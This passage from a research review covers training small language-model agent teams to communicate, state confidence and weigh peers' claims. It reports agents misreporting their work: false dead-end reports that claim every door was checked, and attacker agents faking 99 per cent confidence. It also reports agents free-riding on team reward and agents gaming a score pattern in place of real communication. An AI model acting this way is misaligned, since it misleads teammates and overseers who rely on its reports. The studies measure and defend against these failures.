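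The order of the doors explains much of the loss. Every agent saw the doors at a junction in the same order, and the agents without messages tended to try the first one. In the mazes that a methodical searcher would solve fastest, these agents succeeded 95 per cent of the time, and messages slightly lowered success. In the slowest fifth of the mazes, they succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and messages raised success by 34 points. The agents trained alone instead split their first moves almost equally among the three doors, so they already spread out by chance.

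Best-of-N is therefore a better comparison. The table gives the difference in success between s³ teams and the same number of agents trained alone, in percentage points:

| Number of agents | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | −8.3 | +4.7 | +9.4 | +7.3 | +0.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |

With four agents, the lead of communicating agents over silent ones was statistically significant before correcting for two comparisons, but not after. With six, it remained significant after the correction. Communication helped about as much as adding two agents, since four communicating agents nearly matched six silent ones, and six nearly matched eight. With more agents, independent search finds almost every exit, so communication can add little. An agent trained in a team was also noticeably worse when it had to work alone.

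The agents divided the maze only roughly. All four announced a branch before reading anything, and 40 per cent of these first announcements duplicated a teammate's, about the rate expected if four agents picked among three doors at random. Only 14 per cent of later announcements were duplicates. Even so, the overlap between the rooms agents visited was nearly half as large with messages as without.

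Individual reward worked as well as team reward here. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can reach the exit, so reports from teammates help each agent earn its own reward. That gives agents a good reason to read messages but a weaker one to send them, because an attempt ended when the first agent got out, and only that agent received a reward. Announcing a branch might keep rivals out of it, but reporting a dead end mostly helped the rivals.

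The agents probably kept sending messages because they had learned to do so from the demonstrations. Throughout reinforcement learning, the teams that started from demonstrations kept using the same two kinds of message, and every agent began with an announcement. Agents in the number task had no such habit. The maze result therefore shows that good communication can last through 200 updates with an individual reward, but not that this reward would teach agents to communicate or preserve the habit over longer training.

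### False reports and agents that believed them

The agents had no reason to mislead each other under the team reward, but some of their reports about the maze were still false. In 82 per cent of reports that a branch was empty, the sender had visited every room in it, and these reports were always true. When the sender had seen at most half the branch, the exit was there 13 per cent of the time. In 65 per cent of these false reports, the sender claimed to have checked every door.

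Teammates acted on such claims. In 32 per cent of the s³ teams that failed, an agent had read a false report about the branch that contained the exit. Teams in which an agent had read such a report succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for other teams. The reports may not have caused the whole difference, because difficult mazes take longer to search, which gives agents more opportunities to make mistakes.

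Training reduced the problem only slightly, if at all. The share of teams in which an agent read a false report fell from 12 to 10 per cent during reinforcement learning, a change barely larger than its margin of error. The fall could also have happened because agents wrote more accurate reports, rather than because they became more sceptical about what they read.

The demonstrations had also taught agents to trust reports. The scripted explorers reported only dead ends that they or a teammate had verified. They skipped any branch that a teammate had called empty, and turned back if they were already inside it. An agent that imitates them has no reason to doubt that the sender finished the search. The number task gives agents no practice in doubting messages either, since only about 1 per cent of later messages under the team reward misstated the sender's number, and teammates could not check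 them.

s³ is therefore strong evidence that agents can learn to send useful messages, but it does not show that they can learn to reject bad ones. Jha and colleagues observed agents trusting unverified reports and suggest training them to track whether a teammate's report is justified. Their experiment also used only two tasks and very small models. They trained each version only once, and their six evaluation seeds repeat the test, not the training, so another training run might give different results.

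### Hugging Face's reproduction

*Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) offers some evidence on whether the number result holds up in another training run. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published it on 26 November as the first part of a series on building swarms. Its example runs in about five hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and costs roughly $50.

According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, four agents shared one copy of Qwen3-0.6B and traded numbers from 1 to 99. The team reward included a penalty for tokens. Over 75 updates, training success rose from an average of 6.6 per cent in the first five updates to 82.3 per cent in the last five, while tokens per team fell from about 13,000 to 8,000. The final model solved 26 of 32 unseen problems (81 per cent).

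A team using the untrained model solved 37.5 per cent of the problems when it tried each one eight times and then chose an answer, using about 103,000 tokens per problem. A trained team solved more than twice as many with a single attempt at each and less than a tenth of the tokens.

This supports the claim that a team reward can quickly teach a tiny model to share numbers. But the test had only 32 problems, and getting 26 right is compatible with a true success rate of about 65 to 91 per cent. A separate run with Hugging Face's training library, TRL, reached 60.9 per cent on unseen problems after 50 updates. The Hugging Face teams wrote far more than the s³ teams, which needed only about 1,000 tokens by the end of their longer training. The reproduction tested number sharing but not the maze, so it provides no evidence on whether agents can divide a search or judge a doubtful report.

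### What else a team reward reinforces

A team reward encourages agents to help each other, but it also reinforces everything else the members of a winning team did. In the maze, 61 per cent of the teams that had read a false report about the exit's branch still succeeded. When one of these teams succeeded and others failed on the same problem, training made agents more likely to send the false report and to believe it. Teams that read false reports fail more often than others, so the average update over many problems should discourage false reports, but the signal is weak.

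The team reward can also do little to discourage an agent from doing nothing. Zhang calls this free-riding and lists it among the ways that training language-model teams goes wrong. In the number task, a silent agent nearly always makes the team fail, so the team reward strongly discourages silence. In the maze, three active agents often find the exit without the fourth, and its idleness raises the team's reward by saving tokens.

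Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found free-riding in ReMA, a system in which one agent plans and monitors a solution, the other does the reasoning, and both receive credit for the final answer. During training, the reasoning agent increasingly sent blank messages or repeated the planner's text. The researchers measured each agent's influence by hiding its contribution from the model and checking how much the next output changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell sharply. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the trained pair scored 74.4, slightly below the untrained pair's 75.0. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score only to 75.6.

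Besides the shared reward, ReMA's training formula contributed to the laziness. It divided each conversation's contribution by its number of turns, so each turn in a successful two-turn conversation counted twice as much as one in a successful four-turn conversation. Conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so the formula reinforced them more strongly. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it. s³ averages over all the tokens in a team, so each token similarly counts more when a successful conversation is shorter. This suits the number task, where one short message per agent is enough, but it could discourage useful discussion on a task that needs more.

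A team can also score well without communicating. In another part of the game with hidden dangers, Malenfant used a method called GEPA to repeatedly rewrite a model's prompt to raise the game score. With the model Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the share of decisions in which agents uncovered the danger for each other fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The dangerous option always had the highest visible value, so the agents could avoid it without a warning. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed that pattern, and to zero when the lowest-valued option became the dangerous one. This experiment used prompt optimization, not reinforcement learning, but agents trained on a team reward could also learn to rely on such a pattern instead of communicating.

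Agents could learn to free-ride, but this is not inevitable. Zarov and colleagues point to an earlier hide-and-seek experiment in which agents with shared weights and a team reward developed a division of labour. Whether an agent learns to contribute depends on how often its contribution decides the result and how clearly that effect shows up in training.

### Credit for single tokens

A more precise training signal could separate the useful parts of a message from the rest. *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gets such a signal from what the agents write next. If a teammate points out an error, that correction contains much more information than a score of 0 for the whole conversation.

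Their method, OPSD4MAS, trains a solver and a verifier that discuss mathematics problems, each based on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. For each response, a separate model reads up to four later responses and picks out facts such as corrections and warnings. The agent that wrote the original response then processes it again with those facts in its context. It does not write anything new. The training program only calculates how likely each of the original tokens would have been if the agent had known the facts:

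token credit = log *p*(token, with later facts) − log *p*(token, without them)

In one conversation, a solver pointed out that 13 × 163 is 2119, not 2123, and that 2123 is 11 × 193. Suppose an agent's earlier response contained the wrong factors, and the agent had given one of those tokens a probability of 0.6. If that probability drops to 0.15 once the agent sees the correction, the token's credit is log(0.15 ÷ 0.6), or about −1.39. A correct token whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.45 gets about +0.41. Training can therefore discourage the error without discouraging the whole response. It adds this credit to the ordinary GRPO signal and gradually reduces the credit's weight.

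This method estimates which parts of a response the agent would have written differently with hindsight. It does not measure what a message caused, as rerunning the conversation without that message does. It requires no new conversations, but it depends on the later messages being right.

Wang and colleagues therefore filter the facts in two steps. They first favour facts that successful attempts at the same problem followed and failed attempts contradicted. They then remove each fact in turn to test whether its presence makes the tokens of a comparatively successful response more likely and those of an unsuccessful one less likely. In one case, a false formula got a perfect score in the first step, but the second step rejected it.

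On six sets of mathematics problems, OPSD4MAS solved an average of 8.9 points more than GRPO with a single attempt. The researchers tested the filters on three of these sets:

| Training signal | Solved with one attempt |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 49.6% |
| GRPO and unprocessed later messages | 33.2% |
| GRPO and extracted facts, unfiltered | 42.6% |
| GRPO and facts after the first filter | 43.0% |
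| GRPO and facts after both filters | 64.9% |

Using the raw messages made training much worse, and extracting facts from them was not enough to fix this. Only the version with both filters beat GRPO, so a trainer can't assume that agents' messages to each other are a good guide to what the agents should have done.

The gain also depended on the separate model, which was instructed to check the mathematics itself, even if a teammate had approved the response, and to treat the teammate's comment as fallible. Some of the facts may therefore reflect that model's ability rather than anything the solver or verifier noticed, and the experiment does not separate these two sources. It also covered only mathematics and one size of model.

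*MAS-OPD* (2026) assigns credit to single tokens in another way, by comparing how well a token fits the agent's own role with how well it fits a different one. Both methods give agents more precise feedback on what they write. But OPSD4MAS uses its filters to choose which messages to trust only during training, so when the solver and verifier work on a new problem, they have to judge each other's claims themselves.

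## Stating confidence and withstanding persuasion

An agent that can't check a teammate's answer can still consider how sure the teammate sounds. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* that a discussion can beat a single agent if the most competent members have the most influence. But agents can't observe competence directly, so influence depends on clues such as how confident an agent is and how confident it seems to others. These clues help only if confident agents are right more often than hesitant ones.

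In *Multi-Model Training for Multi-Agent Communication Skills*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Elias Stengel-Eskin described using speaker–listener games to train models to express confidence accurately, respond well to good and bad persuasion, and write reasoning that reflects how they reached their answers. In these games, one model writes a message, another reacts to it, and training uses the reaction to improve the model being trained.

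### Sounding sure only when right

Untrained models often sound as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. They can convey confidence through a number, an authoritative tone or an invented backstory, such as claiming to remember seeing a film in the cinema. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained speaker models so that a listener would accept their right answers and reject their wrong ones.

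The researchers sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Another copy of Mistral-7B acted as the listener and gave each response a probability of acceptance. Its prompt told it to ignore its own knowledge, and the researchers deleted the answer itself from the response, so the listener had to go by the wording. A response counted as accepted if its probability was above the median, 0.66. The researchers then ranked the possible outcomes:

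1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

When a listener accepts an emphatic wrong response and rejects a hesitant wrong response to the same question, training should favour the hesitant one. The model was trained on about 14,000 such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so the model generates no new responses during training.

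The researchers measured how often the listener was more likely to accept a randomly chosen right answer than a randomly chosen wrong one. With the untrained Mistral-7B as speaker, this happened 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. LACIE raised the figure to 74 per cent, while training the speaker only to prefer right answers raised it to 58 per cent.

Human listeners benefited too. Five people judged the original and trained models' answers to 100 questions, and the researchers excluded cases in which the person already knew the answer. People accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, while the number of right answers they accepted hardly changed, from 31 to 30.

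The trained model was about as accurate as before when it gave an answer, so it had mainly learned to express doubt. It also declined to answer 25 per cent of the test questions, up from 1 per cent, although none of its training examples showed a refusal to answer. But the ranking did not depend on whether supporting details were true, and the trained model gave more of these details. LACIE therefore makes a speaker's confidence more informative, but it does not make the speaker's stated reasons more truthful.

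LACIE resembles training with a fixed partner, because the listener that judged the speaker's words was not learning. However, the listener judged them before training began, so it never reacted to the speaker's later behaviour.

### Hedging for the team

A team reward can teach a similar skill without a ranking of outcomes. In *Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025), an agent with no tools asked two helpers a question. One helper could search Wikipedia and the other medical abstracts. Each helper gave an answer and could mark it as uncertain, and the asker then chose a final answer. All three agents shared the weights of Gemma2-9B, so this was co-training. The reward depended on the final answer, minus a small penalty for each search, and the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned the model on successful conversations.

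A simplified version of the game shows why hedging is worthwhile. Suppose one helper is right 90 per cent of the time after searching and the other 40 per cent. Either is right 30 per cent of the time when it guesses. Searching deducts 0.05 from the searcher's reward. Helpers sound confident when they search and hedge when they guess. The asker takes the more confident answer, or picks at random if both sound equally sure.

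If both helpers search, the final answer is right 65 per cent of the time and each earns 0.60. If the weaker helper hedges instead, the answer is right 90 per cent of the time and that helper earns 0.90, so it does better by letting the other helper be the confident one. But if their searches are almost equally good, there can be two stable outcomes, and in one the weaker helper sounds confident.

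In the experiment, training made the model much better at answering confidently when it was likely to be right and hedging when it wasn't. It did almost as well as a model that learned directly from examples labelled right or wrong. Training also reduced the share of biomedical questions on which the Wikipedia helper searched from 97 per cent to 18 per cent. Before training, the mostly irrelevant search results had made its answers worse. After training, its score rose from 0.42 to 0.54 out of 1.

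The helpers' stated confidence became much less accurate when the asker could see which helper had which tool. The asker could then choose answers by their source, so the helpers had less reason to signal uncertainty. A team that knows its members' specialities may need stated confidence less.

### Accepting good corrections

Listeners can fail by abandoning a right answer or by refusing to give up a wrong one. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) addresses both failures with persuasion-balanced training (PBT).

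The training data came from discussions of trivia questions between Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model first answered alone, because otherwise the second to answer generally adopted the first one's answer. They then took turns as persuader and listener, for up to four turns in total. At each turn, the researchers generated several alternative replies, each starting a new branch, so that a discussion formed a tree. Persuaders argued from logic, emotion or credibility, and the researchers prompted listeners to be either receptive or resistant.

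A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points of everything that followed from it:

score of a reply = 1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0, + the scores of the replies to it

Suppose a listener keeps its right answer and the next two replies are also right, for a score of 3. In another branch, the listener gives in and only one later reply is right, for a score of 1. Training then favours resisting, though it favours giving in when that leads to the higher score. Examples where resisting scored higher were more common, so the researchers discarded some of them to balance the two kinds. They then fine-tuned models on the preferred replies and applied DPO.

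PBT is therefore preference training on generated dialogues. The learner has no new conversations during training, and the other agent's messages are recorded text, so this most resembles training with scripted peers. Unlike with an ordinary script, the scores reflect how live models responded to each reply, so they also contain some information about what is worth saying.

The researchers tested the models on new discussions, half with a wrong message that threatened a right answer and half with a right message that could correct a wrong one. The table gives the share of each kind that ended with the right answer:

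| Training | Llama 8B, kept a right answer | Llama 8B, accepted a correction | Llama 70B, kept a right answer | Llama 70B, accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 59% | 55% | 62% |
| Acceptance only | 28% | 57% | 42% | 66% |
| Resistance only | 55% | 19% | 51% | 14% |
| Both (PBT) | 62% | 60% | 80% | 69% |

Training on resistance alone made the models stubborn because disagreeing was always the preferred behaviour in their examples, so they had no reason to distinguish good arguments from bad ones. In some runs, the 70-billion-parameter model learned to refuse to answer questions, which explains why it became no better at defending right answers. PBT helped the larger model even though both models in the training dialogues were much smaller.

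PBT also stopped the larger model from changing its answers when challenged without a reason. When the researchers replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73 to 40 per cent, while the PBT model's stayed at 73 per cent.

Without PBT, the results of teams pairing an 8-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one depended on which model spoke first, because the first speaker was also the first to hear the other's argument. When the stronger model went first, its accuracy on trivia questions fell most of the way to the weaker one's level. Training the stronger model with PBT raised the team's average over both orders from 71.7 to about 74 per cent. When it went first, the trained model still scored 2.1 points lower than the untrained 70-billion-parameter model working alone. On these questions, PBT mostly prevented discussion from lowering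 accuracy.

To find out what made a trained model switch answers, the researchers tried to predict the 8-billion-parameter model's decisions. They predicted 96 per cent of them correctly using only the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the messages sounded made no significant difference.

A listener trained with PBT should therefore be hard to fool with a show of confidence. But it may also ignore the honest signals of confidence that LACIE teaches speakers to send, possibly because its training dialogues came from models without confidence training, whose tone was a poor guide to their accuracy.

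### Reasoning that others can follow

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the group's follow-up paper, addressed the talk's third skill using live partners and GRPO. The researchers cut off a speaker model's reasoning after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of its length, and three other models, which were not being trained, continued from each point. The speaker earned a point whenever one of them reached the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer was right.

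This reward made the reasoning easier to follow but lowered the accuracy of the speaker, Qwen3-14B, by an average of 3.2 points. Combining it with a reward for right answers in a single score worked badly because the two goals conflicted. Training the speaker to be clear and then separately fine-tuning it on right answers worked better, and raised accuracy 1.8 points above the original model's.

The researchers also tested whether explanations were honest by adding a hint to the question, such as a user's guess at the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the final version acknowledged the hint 2.5 points more often than the original. When each response had only one randomly chosen listener, the gains disappeared on both data sets they checked. Using three copies of the speaker as listeners preserved most of the gain in accuracy but much less of the gain in honesty, so variety among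 the listeners mattered.

### TalkMesh

*Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models* (Turkcan, September 2026) combines confidence and revision in a system called TalkMesh. Each agent first solves the problem alone. A confidence head, a small set of added weights, then estimates the probability that the agent's solution is right. The most confident agent broadcasts a short hint with the key idea, the critical step and its answer. Only agents whose solutions score below 0.5, or that have no answer, read the hint and try again. They keep the revision only if the confidence head scores it higher than their first attempt.

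Finally, the agents vote, with each vote weighted by confidence. Neighbours can repeatedly average their tallies until the tallies agree, so the agents don't need a central counter. This gave the same answer as a central count on 99.4 per cent of problems.

The confidence head learned from solutions labelled right or wrong, while GRPO trained the policy that writes hints and revisions. A revision gets a reward of 1 if it corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it spoils a right one and 0 otherwise. A hint's reward is the average for the agents that receive it. If two of four agents correct their answers after a hint, one abandons a right answer and one stays wrong, the hint's reward is 0.25. Training compares four hints for the same problem, which assigns credit more precisely than one score for the whole team.

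The speaker and listeners share this policy, so TalkMesh uses co-training for hints and revisions. But the component that judges them was trained separately, on labelled examples, as in ADMAC.

Turkcan tested three small models, the first on school mathematics problems and the other two on harder ones:

| Method | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3-1.7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 agents, majority vote | 56.8% | 37.8% | 49.2% |
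| 32 agents, vote weighted by confidence | 65.5% | 41.7% | 59.0% |
| 32 agents, with untrained hints and revisions | 68.0% | 45.0% | 66.0% |
| 32 agents, with trained hints and revisions | 70.5% | 46.3% | 72.2% |
| 3 agents, with trained hints and revisions | 57.6% | 42.4% | 60.3% |

Three agents matched or beat a majority vote over 32 samples while writing at most six texts: three solutions, a hint and two revisions. But the majority vote had no confidence head. When Turkcan added one, the 32 samples clearly beat the three agents with the smallest model and did slightly worse than them with the other two models.

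With 32 agents, the confidence head accounts for 4 to 10 points of the improvement over a majority vote. Untrained hints and revisions add 2.5 to 7 points, and training them adds another 1.3 to 6.2. Agents in the comparison without messages also got no second attempt, so some of the benefit of hints may come from trying again.

### Faked confidence and shared errors

These methods rely on agents reporting their confidence honestly, but a dishonest agent can claim any number. Turkcan tested the effect of dishonest agents by having four of eight submit the same wrong answer, claim 99 per cent confidence and send a misleading hint if chosen to speak. With all three models, a majority vote got none of the 150 test problems right. A mesh that used the claimed figures without checking them and accepted every revision got at most 0.7 per cent right.

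In the defended mesh, agents ignored the claims, scored every solution with the confidence head and applied the usual test to revisions. With Qwen3.5-0.8B, the mesh solved 50.7 per cent of problems, compared with 66.7 per cent without attackers. A majority vote among the four honest agents would have solved 47.3 per cent. The defence therefore removed most of the attackers' influence, though it couldn't replace the work that four honest agents would have done in the attackers' place. The attackers faked their confidence, but Turkcan did not have them search for wrong solutions that the confidence head would rate highly, which would be a harder test.

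Having agents score each other's answers can also help, without special training. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) placed one dishonest agent among seven and had it claim complete confidence. In one test on 30 commonsense questions, when agents deferred to neighbours that reported higher confidence, the accuracy of the four strongest agents, all based on GPT-5, fell from 85 to 17 per cent. When each agent instead scored its neighbours' answers itself and discarded up to three that scored below its own, the strong agents' accuracy barely changed, from 83 to 82 per cent.

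*Persuasion from Within* (2026) instead calculates confidence from the probabilities that the sender's model assigns to the tokens of its answer. This prevents the sender from just claiming high confidence, but the method requires access to the sender's model, and a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

A receiver's own scoring helps only if the receiver can recognize the sender's mistakes. Suppose a sender is right 70 per cent of the time, and the receiver approves 90 per cent of its right answers. If the receiver also approves 20 per cent of the wrong answers, 91 per cent of the answers it approves are right. If it shares many of the sender's misconceptions and approves 60 per cent of the wrong answers, only 78 per cent of the answers it approves are right, which is little better than the 70 per cent it would get without checking.

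Such overlap is common even between different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, and models acting as judges often approved mistakes they would have made themselves.

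Adding more opinions doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

Training on labelled answers can partly correct for shared errors. The agents in TalkMesh's main test all used the same model, so a majority vote tended to settle on that model's most common answer, right or wrong. The confidence head had learned from labelled solutions which of the model's answers tended to be wrong, and the weighted vote did better. A PBT listener has also learned from labelled answers, but it compares claims using its own probabilities, so it is still vulnerable to a mistake that it rates as probable.

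For some claims, as in the four-number task, the receiver has nothing to compare them with. The same is true in Turkcan's traffic simulation, where each of 16 junctions sees only its own camera feed, and junctions further back must rely on warnings about blocked roads. In ten severe scenarios, delivering the warnings cut the average delay by 23.6 seconds per person.

Turkcan also tried a dishonest junction that kept reporting a false blockage. The false reports did no harm under a rule that passed on a warning only after two different junctions had reported the same road. But the 23.6-second benefit comes from runs without this rule, so it is unclear how many true warnings the rule would hold back. The rule also wouldn't stop false warnings from two junctions working together, or from two copies of a model that misread the traffic in the same way.

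## Learning from a track record whom to believe

An agent that cannot check a claim may still know how reliable the sender has been. Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers tested whether language models use the sender's track record and whether training can teach them to. Both trained one model at a time with scripted peers.

### A quiz with prepared peers

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduced KAIROS, a multiple-choice quiz with about 3,000 questions on reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creative problem-solving. The model first answers each question alone. It then sees the question again, with answers from three to six peers and a record of four earlier rounds, and gives a final answer.

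The researchers build the peers' answers around the model's own first answer, so each model takes a slightly different test. Each peer behaves in one of three ways:

| Peer's behaviour | If the model was right | If the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Repeats the right answer | Repeats the model's wrong answer |
| Hard opposition | Gives the wrong answer that the model finds most plausible | Gives a different wrong answer that the model finds plausible |
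| Easy opposition | Gives the wrong answer that the model finds least plausible | Gives the right answer |

The peers' "trust level" is the share of the earlier rounds in which they agreed with the model, whether or not the model was right. Suppose the model got two of the four earlier questions right. A peer that gave the same four answers has a trust level of 100 per cent, although half its answers were wrong. A peer that got all four right agreed with the model only twice, so its trust level is 50 per cent. The version of the study published in 2026, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, replaces "trust" with "rapport", a more accurate word for this measure.

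The record also can't help a model work out who is right in the current round, because the program picks each peer's behaviour at random, regardless of the record. KAIROS can therefore show whether past agreement sways a model, but a model can't score higher by studying the record. Past agreement did sway the models. Against hard opposition, the untrained Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5 per cent of its right answers when its peers had never agreed with it, and 54.0 per cent when they had always agreed with it.

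### Resistance and utility

KAIROS measures the two ways in which peers can change an answer. Resistance is the share of initially right answers that the model keeps after hearing from its peers. Utility is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects. If *a* is the model's accuracy alone, then:

accuracy with peers = *a* × resistance + (1 − *a*) × utility

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly by itself. With a resistance of 75 per cent, it keeps 30 of its 40 right answers, and with a utility of 20 per cent, it corrects 12 of its 60 wrong ones. Its peers have therefore raised its score slightly, from 40 to 42.

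Now suppose the model improves and gets 64 questions right alone, but responds to peers as before. It keeps 48 of its right answers and corrects about 7 of the 36 wrong ones, which leaves it with 55, 9 fewer than it got alone. Hearing from peers now lowers its score because it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct.

### Better accuracy and a larger drop

Song and colleagues tried to improve five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tested two prompts, one to encourage the model to think for itself and one to make it reconsider its answer. They also fine-tuned models on correct answers to quiz rounds, and used GRPO with a reward for the right final answer.

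The best version of GRPO reached an average accuracy of 60.7 per cent with peers. The prompt that encouraged independence reached 52.4 per cent, about the same as the untrained models, and the prompt to reconsider 48.2 per cent. Fine-tuning did worst, at 44.2 per cent. The fine-tuned models had learned to imitate correct answers without practising how to reach them while peers disagreed.

However, the paper's abstract concludes that GRPO made models less robust to peers. It measures robustness as the relative change in accuracy when peers appear:

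robustness = (accuracy with peers − accuracy alone) ÷ accuracy alone

After GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B scored much higher on reasoning questions, both alone and with peers, but it now did worse with peers than alone. The untrained model scored 40.0 per cent alone and 41.9 per cent with peers, a relative gain of 4.8 per cent. The trained model scored 64.4 per cent alone and 55.1 per cent with peers, a relative loss of 14.4 per cent.

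These results are almost identical to those in the numerical example, where resistance and utility stayed the same. A fall in this measure of robustness therefore doesn't show that training made a model more gullible. Across all the models, Song and colleagues found that resistance after GRPO was within one percentage point of its original level and utility had improved.

The evidence for a general loss of robustness is also inconsistent. Average accuracy over all kinds of question fell by 7.3 per cent after GRPO and by 7.7 per cent without training. *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* revises the conclusion, reporting that larger models resist peers better and that carefully configured GRPO improves both robustness and overall performance in smaller ones.

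A more useful comparison for the choice between training methods is whether the model saw peers during training. The researchers ran GRPO both ways, and the results for Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning questions were:

| Test | Trained without peers: alone | Trained without peers: with peers | Trained with peers: alone | Trained with peers: with peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and other reasoning puzzles | 83.5% | 65.3% | 76.6% | 74.3% |
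| Code prediction | 78.7% | 64.9% | 73.6% | 70.6% |
| Mathematics | 81.4% | 67.6% | 71.2% | 73.9% |

The model trained with scripted peers did better in a group, but worse alone, than the model trained without peers. Qwen2.5-14B also did better with peers on all three tests if it had trained with them. But the advantage nearly disappeared for Qwen2.5-3B, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did worse on code and mathematics after training with peers.

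### What a reward for right answers taught

In KAIROS, it is sensible to ignore the record. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which the record is worth using. The learner has two peers. One was right in all five earlier rounds and is right again now, and the other is always wrong. The record lists the earlier questions and the peers' answers without marking which were correct, so the learner has to work that out.

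The researchers trained small models with GRPO, rewarding them only for a right final answer. They then tested them in two situations that had not occurred in training. In one, the peers swapped roles, so the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other gave the right one. In the other, both peers were wrong. The results for Qwen 2.5-3B on Math500 problems were:

| What the learner saw | Before training | After training | Peers swapped | Both peers wrong |
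|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 51.4% | 64.9% | | |
| The record and the peers' answers | 67.6% | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| The record and the peers' answers with their reasoning | 56.7% | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |

The swap suggests that accuracy rose from 56.7 to 86.5 per cent mostly because the learner had learned to compare the two arguments in front of it, not because it had learned whom to trust. A learner that relied on the record would have followed the formerly reliable peer to the wrong answer, and its accuracy would have fallen sharply. Instead, it fell by 5.4 points. This drop is probably two problems, since all the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/37, which suggests a test of only 37 problems. On coding questions, accuracy rose slightly after the swap, from 86.5 to 89.2 per cent.

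The other test shows that the learner relied little on its own solutions. With two wrong peers, its accuracy fell to 48.7 per cent. If it had solved each problem and used the peers as a check, its accuracy should have stayed near the 64.9 per cent of the model that trained alone. When the learner saw the peers' answers without their reasoning, its accuracy fell to 5.4 per cent, so the wrong peers nearly always misled it.

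Training had given the learner no reason to behave differently. One of the two peers was always right, so the learner could earn the full reward by choosing well between them and never had to reject both. The trust game described earlier showed the same dependence on training partners.

### Judging the peers first

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Epistemic Context Learning (ECL), splits the task into two steps:

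1. The model reads only the record and names the most reliable peer. It cannot see the current question or the current answers.
2. The model reads its own judgement of the peers, the current question and the peers' current answers, and then gives a final answer. It no longer sees the record.

In the first step, the agent gets a reward of 1 for naming the reliable peer and 0 otherwise. In the second, it is rewarded for a correct final answer. To compute the first reward, the trainer must know which peer is reliable. This is easy when the trainer wrote the script.

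Hiding the current question is essential. When the researchers added the reward for naming the reliable peer but let the model see everything at once, accuracy with reasoning fell from 86.5 to 75.7 per cent. The model used clues in the current round to guess which peer was reliable, so it still didn't learn to use the peers' track record.

With the two steps and a reward only for the final answer, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 94.6 per cent on the mathematics problems, and with the additional reward it scored 100 per cent. A model that identifies the reliable peer can copy its answer without doing any mathematics, which makes the perfect score less surprising.

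A track record can help even a learner that often misjudges past answers, because the record lets it combine several weak judgements. Suppose the learner has a 70 per cent chance of recognizing which of two peers was right in each earlier round. If its mistakes are independent, it will favour the right peer in at least three of five rounds 84 per cent of the time. If harder questions lower its chance to 55 per cent in each round, that figure falls to 59 per cent, which is hardly better than a guess.

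The main experiments show the same pattern. They used four peers and two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and GPQA, which has harder science questions. After training, Qwen 3-4B named the reliable peer 98.9 per cent of the time on MMLU-Pro but only 50.0 per cent of the time on GPQA, where chance is 25 per cent. GPT-5-mini named the reliable peer 92.5 per cent of the time on GPQA without any training in the method.

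### Small models with a record, large models without

In the harder version of the main test, one peer argued for the right answer and three argued confidently for wrong ones. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the peers showed their reasoning. The researchers trained the two smallest models with reinforcement learning and only prompted the others to follow the two steps.

| Model | Without the record | With ECL | With ECL, trusted peer now wrong |
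|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 78.9% | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| Qwen 3-30B | 81.1% | 92.2% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
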